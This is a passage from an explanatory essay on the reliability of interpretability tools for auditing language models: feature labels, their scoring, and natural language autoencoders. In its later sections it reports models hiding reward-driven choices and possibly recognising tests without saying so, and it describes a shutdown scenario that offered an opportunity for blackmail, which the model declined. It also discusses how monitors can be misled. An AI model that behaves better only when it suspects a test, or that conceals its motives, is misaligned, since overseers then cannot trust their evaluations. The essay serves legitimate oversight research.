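- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly.
- One reported the contradictory readings accurately and had followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

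Three of the four students in the middle group remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right. The flow had actually been far below normal. Since the questions came after the decision, the students may have noticed the low reading and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. General forgetfulness is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. But this argument rests on only four people, so the study needs repeating with a larger group.

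Only one of the 11 knowingly overruled the evidence. If auditors behave the same way, a record that an auditor opened a feature's top-activating texts is weak evidence that the auditor compared them with the label.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of such experiments, links poor monitoring of automation to having several tasks at once. The students in the capsule also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. An auditor with several hundred features to review before a model's release may be in a similar position.

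A long run of correct outputs could make this worse, because each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. The evidence is mixed. Students who had never seen the aid fail trusted it more as it kept being right, but they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (three of 22 students) than after five (six of 22).

### A printed diagnosis as a starting point

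Anchoring is another possible reason for accepting a wrong label. A person who reads a suggestion first may start from it and adjust too little. Heart tracings, or electrocardiograms (ECGs), are a good place to look for this because they come with printed computer readings.

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 junior doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round, the ECGs had no printed diagnosis. In another, each had a single diagnosis, and the researchers made half of these wrong. In the last round, each had four possible diagnoses, one of which was right.

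Doctors training in cardiology accepted a single wrong diagnosis 30.7% of the time, and doctors from other specialties did so 42.3% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance. They accepted nearly 90% of the correct diagnoses. Both groups were less accurate with a wrong diagnosis than with none, so the printed diagnosis caused some of the errors. In an earlier, smaller experiment by Tsai and colleagues, 30 residents read 23 tracings, and wrong computer readings influenced them too.

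Both groups did better with four diagnoses than with none. Novotny and colleagues take this as support for anchoring, because four competing suggestions leave the doctor without a single anchor, but there are simpler explanations. The correct diagnosis was always among the four, which made the task a multiple-choice test, and this round always came last, when the doctors had already seen the tracings twice. The results for single diagnoses don't isolate anchoring either, because a doctor who barely glanced at the tracing would make the same mistakes as one who studied it with the printed diagnosis in mind.

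A wrong computer reading can also influence what doctors do without changing how they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009), 110 residents assessed one ECG with a short description of the patient, and some of them also saw a wrong computer reading. It had no measurable effect on how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of the residents who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who had not seen it.

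The gap remained among residents who had reached the same conclusion about the tracing. Of those who thought it showed a poor blood supply to the heart, 54% recommended the procedure if they had seen the wrong reading and 25% if they had not. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect might be very different for others. Similarly, an auditor could write that the label "deception" is doubtful and still be more likely to recommend delaying the model's release because of having seen it.

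Wrong ECG readings also have consequences outside experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* studied 988 primary care patients in Sweden whose ECG machine had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The machine was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received blood thinners they should not have had. The patients' records can't show whether the physicians skipped the tracing, looked at it without taking it in, or started from the printed diagnosis and failed to revise it.

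### Testing a "deception" label only on deception

None of these experiments involved interpretability tools, so we are only inferring that auditors test labels as selectively as physicians tested the drug. For example, an auditor who sees that feature 4127 is labeled "deception" might check the label by testing whether the feature fires on texts about deception, because those are the obvious texts to try.

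Suppose the feature really responds to quarrels. It fires on 80% of texts that contain a quarrel and 5% of texts that don't, whether or not they involve deception. The auditor writes 20 texts about deception, and 18 of them involve a quarrel, because stories about lies tend to include someone getting angry about them. The feature fires on about 14 or 15 of the 20, so the "deception" label seems right.

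The auditor has measured the feature's sensitivity to deception, but not how often it fires when deception is absent. This is the position of the physician who gave every patient the drug. The quantity that the auditor needs has the same form as before:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{deception}) - P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{no deception})$$

Adding some honest texts is a start, but a careless choice of texts can make the mistake more convincing. If the auditor picks recipes, weather reports and the like, perhaps two of 20 honest texts will contain a quarrel. The feature will then fire on about 73% of the deceptive texts and 13% of the honest ones, an apparently decisive difference of 60 points:

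| | Fires on texts about deception | Fires on honest texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a quarrel | 80% | 80% |
| Without a quarrel | 5% | 5% |
| All the auditor's texts | 73% | 13% |

As with the drug, the auditor has to make the comparison within each row. This requires honest quarrels, such as two friends arguing about whose turn it is to cook, and calm lies, such as a polite message confirming a refund that never went out. The auditor has to try texts on which the label "deception" and some rival description would lead to different predictions, but doesn't have to know in advance that quarrels are the problem.

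Selective testing can also hide a useful feature, such as the one that tracks lying but is labelled "formal correspondence". That feature is in the same position as the "lowly sensitive" patients, and it may keep its wrong label simply because nobody collects the evidence against it.

An auditor has two advantages over the physicians. The auditor can try another hundred texts with little effort and without depriving a patient of treatment, and can choose those texts, whereas the physicians had to take patients as they came. But the physicians learned for certain whether each patient had recovered, and an auditor may never get such a definite answer about a model's real conversations.

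## How reliable are the labels on a feature dashboard?

A label such as "deception" is in effect a prediction about which texts will activate a feature. Researchers can test that prediction because a program can determine exactly whether the feature fires on a given text. The free-text explanations of an NLA are harder to check because nobody can look up what a model was "thinking". Automated labelling includes a test of each label against the feature's activations, and Neuronpedia displays the resulting score for some of its labels.

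### Writing and scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues released Delphi, an open-source library that many researchers use for automated labelling. It works in three steps:

1. A program runs the model over a large collection of text and records where each feature fires.
2. A language model reads some short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label.
3. A second language model, the scorer, reads the label and tries to predict where the feature fires in other passages. Better predictions give the label a higher score.

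Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text and showed the labelling model 40 passages per feature. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, so nobody reads most of the labels until an auditor opens the dashboard.

The scorer can make its predictions in several ways. In simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat a_t$ and the real strengths $a_t$:

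$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions are perfectly correlated with the feature's activations, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small mixture of top-activating and random texts. The score therefore barely tests the label on weak and moderate activations.

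In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and accepts those that it expects to activate the feature. A common score is balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{accept} \mid \text{feature fires}) + P(\text{reject} \mid \text{feature silent})\big]$$

Detection doesn't test whether the label identifies the right token. It is also an easy test, because the passages that don't activate the feature are usually random. Like the recipes and weather reports in the earlier example, they rarely contain a quarrel, so the label "deception" could score well even if feature 4127 responds to quarrels instead.

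In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. This tests whether the label describes the right tokens, but it can miss whether the label describes the right context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked, which gave a fuzzing score of 0.90. But nearly every passage contains such a verb, so the label didn't help the scorer decide which passages would activate the feature, and the score on that task, called detection, was only 0.43.

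The median label in the tests scored 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for a label taken at random from another feature. A typical label is therefore much better than a random one, but a scorer using it still misjudges about a quarter of the passages.

None of these scores measures whether the feature affects what the model does. To test that, Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature and score how well the resulting text matches a label. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test, so some features that look meaningless from their activating texts may have an effect that is easy to describe.

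### What people find when they check the labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand in 2026, for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activations, survive edge cases, have clear limits, mention any effect on the model's output and be short enough to use. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

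| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| About inputs when the feature concerned outputs | 7 | A description of the texts that activated a feature, which really anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
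| Unreadable | 3 | 89 words about days and times where 14 would have been enough |

With only 50 labels, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Excluding the three unreadable labels, which waste an auditor's time but probably don't mislead anyone, lowers it to 32%. Counting only the two plainly false labels would be too generous, because a label can describe a feature's activating texts well and still give an auditor the wrong idea of what the feature does. Delphi can't detect this problem because it doesn't use the output tokens that the feature promotes.

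*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of bad labels from Neuronpedia. One label referred to web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. The other label referred to third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper promotes a rival labelling method, and the examples were selected to support it, so they are evidence of how wrong a label can be but not of how often labels are wrong.

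A larger check gave a less favourable estimate. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps researchers sort features by whether their labels are good and, if not, what went wrong. Three interpretability researchers used it on an SAE with 16,384 features, each with labels from three language models. They classed 45% to 51% of the features as "well explained" and 43% to 46% as "noisy", meaning that their activating texts had no coherent pattern. If this is right, a better labelling model wouldn't help much, because the noisy features have no good label to find.

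But each researcher spent only roughly two hours, too little time to read 16,384 labels. They each put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The classifier was not very good at this, scoring between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect when Kim and colleagues compared its choices with more careful judgements. Only 18% to 24% of the hand-sorted features were noisy, about half the share in the full set. The hand-sorted features also weren't a random sample, since the program was designed to show the researchers ambiguous cases. Noisy features are clearly common in this SAE, but the claim that about half the labels are good is a rough guess.

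The sessions also produced a small example of anchoring. One researcher read phrases from the labels before looking at the activating texts, and later reversed three judgements. For one feature, the researcher looked for texts that matched the phrase "missing", found few and rejected the label, then noticed on a second look that the texts expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". In this case, reading the label first led the researcher to rely on it too little rather than too much.

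### Why did experts score worse than the software?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked human interpretability experts to write labels. The experts could use everything on Neuronpedia, including steering and testing their own texts, whereas Delphi only looks at activating passages. The researchers also built an AI agent that could run similar experiments. They then scored all three sets of labels on 27 features:

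| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels scored highest on only one of the 27 features. There are several reasons to think this happened because the scoring method gives good labels low scores, rather than because the experts wrote bad ones.

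The clearest example is a feature that Delphi labelled as the phrase "so far". The human label included "thus far" and "to date" as well as "so far". Delphi's label scored 97.5% for detection and the human label scored 59%. Almost all of the activating passages must have contained "so far", so a scorer that applied the human label correctly would have accepted them too. Also accepting "thus far" and "to date" would have lowered the score only slightly, because those phrases rarely occur in random passages. The scorer seems to have misapplied the longer label.

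The embedding column supports this. That score measures how similar a label and a passage are in meaning, without using a language model as a judge, and the human labels scored nearly as well as the others. Human labels can also score well on detection and fuzzing. When Paulo and colleagues collected human labels for 100 features, the median scores were 0.74 and 0.75, almost identical to those of the best language models. The experts in the later study instead wrote their labels to cover edge cases and effects on the output.

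Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no neat description. That could explain why the agent and Delphi did about equally well, but not why the experts fell so far below both. A better explanation is that experts who investigate a feature carefully find its weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much messier than the top ones. They then add qualifications that the scorer can't apply. The experts' labels may still have been worse in some cases, since Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels by their own criteria, without a blind comparison, and a label that confuses a language model might also confuse a hurried auditor.

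Optimising for the scores can also make labels worse. The agent in this study reworded one label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It also rarely used steering, which could have revealed the feature's effects on the output but didn't improve the scores.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results from an agent that revises its labels. For example, it found that a feature labelled as being about technology and troubleshooting responded to informal French. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the agent made up to four revisions for each original label. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, so these win rates are weak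 evidence that the revisions helped.

### Can an auditor rely on a label's score?

Trusting labels with high scores can mislead an auditor who can't check every label. Kim and colleagues sorted the features automatically, using fixed thresholds on the scores and other statistics, and this procedure classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The three researchers, with help from their classifiers, recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

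A high fuzzing score may not require a label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and the pipeline cuts them so that the strongest activation is nearly always on the ninth token. That token is therefore almost always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. Chen accepted every passage with a mark on the ninth token, ignoring the label and the text. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

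Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the pipeline's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969. Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test data lists the top-activating texts first. Simply predicting activity in the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

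The language models showed little sign of using these shortcuts. In the few fuzzing items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. The labels also contain real information. Chen tested a different scorer on ordinary text without the shortcut. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, which fell to 0.013 when Chen gave it the labels of other features. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret on its own, because ignoring the label gives 0.98. An auditor would also need to see the best score possible without the label on the same passages.

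The score can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from two models repeatedly, changing the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the labelling model or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

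$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

They treat values below 0.5 as poor. When only the random draw changed, no score had a value above 0.35, and simulation was around zero. The top ten features by simulation or detection score overlapped between draws about as much as they would by chance. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even when the label was reworded without changing its meaning. But Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of labels.

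Average label scores can be stable even when individual scores are not, which could explain why Chanin's (2026) results in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* seem to contradict those above. Chanin scored one SAE's labels five times with different random seeds, and the average barely moved (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). Van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly stable averages. But even if every feature's score shifted at random by about 10 percentage points, the average over 1,000 features would shift by only about 0.3 points. Stable averages therefore offer some reassurance to a researcher comparing two very different SAEs, but they don't show an auditor that the label on a particular feature is reliable.

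Reliability can be low because labels' scores vary widely, or because most labels deserve similar scores and small random changes are enough to change their ranking. In either case, an auditor has no good reason to prefer a label that scored 0.85 once to another that scored 0.80.

A perfectly repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested some other SAE benchmarks on artificial data with known features, and scores on one of them got worse as the SAE got better. Label scores can't be checked this way because the artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also reports that in several settings, SAEs got similar average scores whether the underlying model was trained or had random weights. A label may therefore describe a real pattern in the text without identifying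 anything the model has learned.

### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Misleading top-activating examples are an old problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in an early language model. The sentences often seemed to share a clear pattern, but it was illusory, partly because any one collection of text covers only a narrow range of English. They advised researchers to use several collections.

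In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concept. Those error rates don't apply to today's dashboards, because SAE features get considerably higher scores than neurons.

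Showing the labelling model a wider range of activations improves the labels for some features and worsens them for others. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The label written from those examples scored 0.74 for detection. A label written from random activations also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another feature, the top examples were about food and leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89. The random examples were so varied that the labelling model wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

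A feature's activating texts can't show which similar texts fail to activate it, whether they are sampled from the top of its activation range or all of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, without showing it the label, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

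The language model could have written bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with real activating texts, without saying which were which. The raters found 79% of the failed imitations and 83% of the genuine texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples. The 6% may be too low for features in general, because the researchers had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, which fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was cut short. Larger SAEs also had lower sensitivity on average, although their more specific features make them attractive to auditors.

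Features can systematically miss text that their labels seem to cover. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia labels on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne chose features that had labels about content rather than language and that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed a reworded English version. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters, even though the words were identical. The method of choosing features probably exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, but doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets. The labels don't mention these limits, so an auditor could use a "deception" feature to monitor Serbian conversations without realising that it works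 mainly in English.

### A label that is right 90% of the time

Suppose that the label "deception" does well in a detection test with 100 passages that activate feature 4127 and 100 that don't. The scorer accepts 90 of the first group and rejects 90 of the second. As a test for whether the feature fires, the label has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Paulo and colleagues used the same balanced design, but real text is nothing like balanced. If the feature fires on 1% of texts, these are the expected numbers for 10,000 of them:

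| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits the text | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Label doesn't fit | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The label picks out 1,080 texts, and only 90 of them activate the feature:

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{label fits}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

The deception label is useful to an auditor who sees the feature activate, because it fits 90% of the texts that activate the feature. But the feature stays inactive on 92% of the texts that fit the label, so its inactivity is almost no evidence of honesty. A balanced detection score doesn't reveal this, because it measures how often the label fits texts that activate the feature, not how often deceptive texts activate the feature.

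Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data. If a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, fewer than 1% of the texts that match its label would activate it. Some of the 990 false matches may be the scorer's mistakes rather than the label's, in which case a larger share of the label's matches would activate the feature. But a test with only 100 silent passages can't settle how often the label is wrong. Even if the scorer correctly rejected all 100, the real rate of false matches among silent texts could easily be as high as 3%. For a feature that fires on 1% of texts, that would still mean about three false matches for every true one.

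In *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 study of vision networks, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues object to the usual practice of showing human raters only the images that activate a neuron most. This tests whether a label fits those images, but not whether other images that fit the label activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also warns against relying on top activations alone or on the mix of top-activating and random texts often used in simulation.

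Checking every image would be expensive, and the raters would make too many mistakes for the result to be reliable. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), puts their error rate at about 13%. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images as containing it and wrongly mark another 1,287. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost about 40-fold by using an image model to choose the most informative images and then combining several people's ratings in a way that accounts for how often raters make mistakes. The 13% error rate came from concepts as clear as "lizard", and people would probably disagree far more often about "deception".

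## Can a written explanation of a model's activations be trusted?

Researchers can test a feature's label against thousands of texts, but they can't test each NLA explanation that way, because an NLA writes a new one for every activation it reads. Suppose the auditor of the refund conversation runs an NLA on the last token before the model's reply and gets this explanation (invented for illustration): "Customer-service exchange about a late refund. The customer has quoted order number 5518. The agent is about to give a reassurance it knows to be false."

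The auditor can check the first two sentences against the conversation, but not the third. That sentence makes, in plain English, the claim about the model's state that feature 4127 could not establish. How much to trust it depends on how the NLA learned to write such sentences.

### How an NLA learns to write explanations

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the audited model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from, computes an activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

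Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always outputting the average.

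The reconstructor learns by regression to predict activations from explanations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement to write explanations that lead to better reconstructions. Neither step checks explanations against the truth, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The loss doesn't require readable English either, and in some early runs the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

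The researchers keep the text readable partly by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style, and partly by training it on written descriptions beforehand. To create these descriptions, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They admit that their prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

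The two models could also have developed a private code, in which the words carried information that the reconstructor could use but a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But the writing got steadily worse during training.

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers an auditor's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Anthropic published its work on them in December 2025. Researchers train an oracle on examples with known answers, so it must generalise to the questions auditors care about. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question moved the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. One oracle,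 asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up rationale about memorable brand names. An NLA is not given a question that could prompt a guess, but its explanation may not mention the subject the auditor is interested in.

### Accurate themes and invented details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from its explanations and compare them with the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the explanation named the general subject correctly but cited a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not contain. The percentages are approximate because Haiku sometimes misclassified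 claims.

False claims were usually related to the text, which makes them harder to spot than nonsense. In the invented explanation, the late refund is probably right, but order number 5518 is probably made up, and such a specific detail makes the whole paragraph sound well informed. More training doesn't fix this, because the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last 10 tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of them were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs. But the 10 explanations aren't independent evidence, because the activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so any bias it has can recur too.

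The reconstructor offers another check, since deleting a claim from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse if the claim reflects something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were noisy. If the auditor deleted the order number and the error barely changed, the number might be false, or it might be true but unimportant to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this only a weak check on a single claim.

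### The dispute over reconstruction and truth

After the method's release, sceptics questioned whether a good reconstruction is much evidence that an explanation is true. Some of them trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the descriptions that the verbalizer and reconstructor first learned from. Claude wrote its best guesses about each snippet for one version and deliberately implausible guesses for another.

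| First descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing plausible. Reinforcement also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible. An NLA can therefore have a high FVE even when its explanations are nearly all wrong.

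The experimenters suggest two ways this could happen. Even when told to write implausible descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and an NLA that learned to do the same might need little else for a decent reconstruction. The false claims may also vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor learns to use. For example, if every passage about medieval Korea produced the same false claim about a king, that claim would help the reconstructor find the right activation.

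Training did remove merely useless material. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description, it disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 steps. The reconstructor could get no information from that sentence because it was always the same, but it can get a lot from a false sentence that changes with the text.

These results don't show that Anthropic's NLAs are equally unreliable. The experimenters used one small, dated model and a fifth as much text as Anthropic's setup for that model. The claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, even though its FVE was lower, at about 0.61. This favours Anthropic's tool, but it also supports the sceptics' main point. The NLA with the better reconstruction was less accurate, so an auditor shouldn't treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

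Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the method's most important limitation is that its explanations can be wrong, and recommends confirming findings by independent methods. The disagreement is about how useful the explanations are before they are confirmed, which is hard to settle because nobody can directly check the most interesting claims.

### Why a correct description of the text isn't enough

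Suppose the auditor checks 50 claims about the refund conversation and all are correct. This shows that the NLA can recover the contents of the conversation from an activation, but not that the model knew its reassurance was false. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so if it can detect that a customer is complaining about a missing refund, it can also guess that the company's reply will be dishonest. That guess would look the same to the auditor as something decoded from the activation.

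Earlier tools had this problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined methods that use one language model to describe another's activations. A common test asks for facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country named in it. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method that trains the describing model to answer questions about activations was right 64% of the time. The untrained model, given only the input text, was also right 64% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the untrained model given only the text did better than the trained method, at 68% against 61%.

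Li and colleagues then created cases where the two models knew different things. When the describing model knew something the examined model didn't, it often filled in the answer from its own knowledge. They did not test NLAs, which are trained differently. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to show that explanations become more informative, and they acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that an NLA reveals more than the text does.

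Even when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, an auditor can't easily tell whether the model made an inference during the conversation or the verbalizer made it afterwards, because the two start with nearly the same knowledge. For instance, an NLA helped AI auditors uncover a planted motivation in an auditing game, but it began as a copy of the model with that motivation, so it had some knowledge of the motivation from the start. Such explanations are still useful for finding out what a model has learned, but they are weaker evidence of what the model was using at a particular token.

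Counterfactual tests give better evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot, and the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers report success only about half the time, and some of the poems were odd.

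The intervention could have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did with a random change. The edited explanation didn't contain the answer, so this is good evidence that the NLA had picked up something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

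In a case similar to the refund example, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's explanations included references to deception. An auditor could easily have reported that the model lied. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result and relied mainly on its own answer.

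### Did the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write down their suspicions, but a model may also suspect a test without writing it down, which is called unverbalized evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

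To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the 50 explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader can recognise when an explanation refers to a test, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is true.

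To investigate that, the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test in seven of those 10. Anthropic gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.
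- They steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted it. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

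The three agree, which is encouraging, but each has a weakness. Tests and real conversations contain different text, and so do the original and rewritten prompts, so a tool that merely described the text would also mention tests less often when the text looked less like a test. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers added the difference at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing what they added.

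The measure may also count a model as believing that it is being tested when the model has only recognised a type of question. For example, one explanation that counted as aware was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science benchmark).

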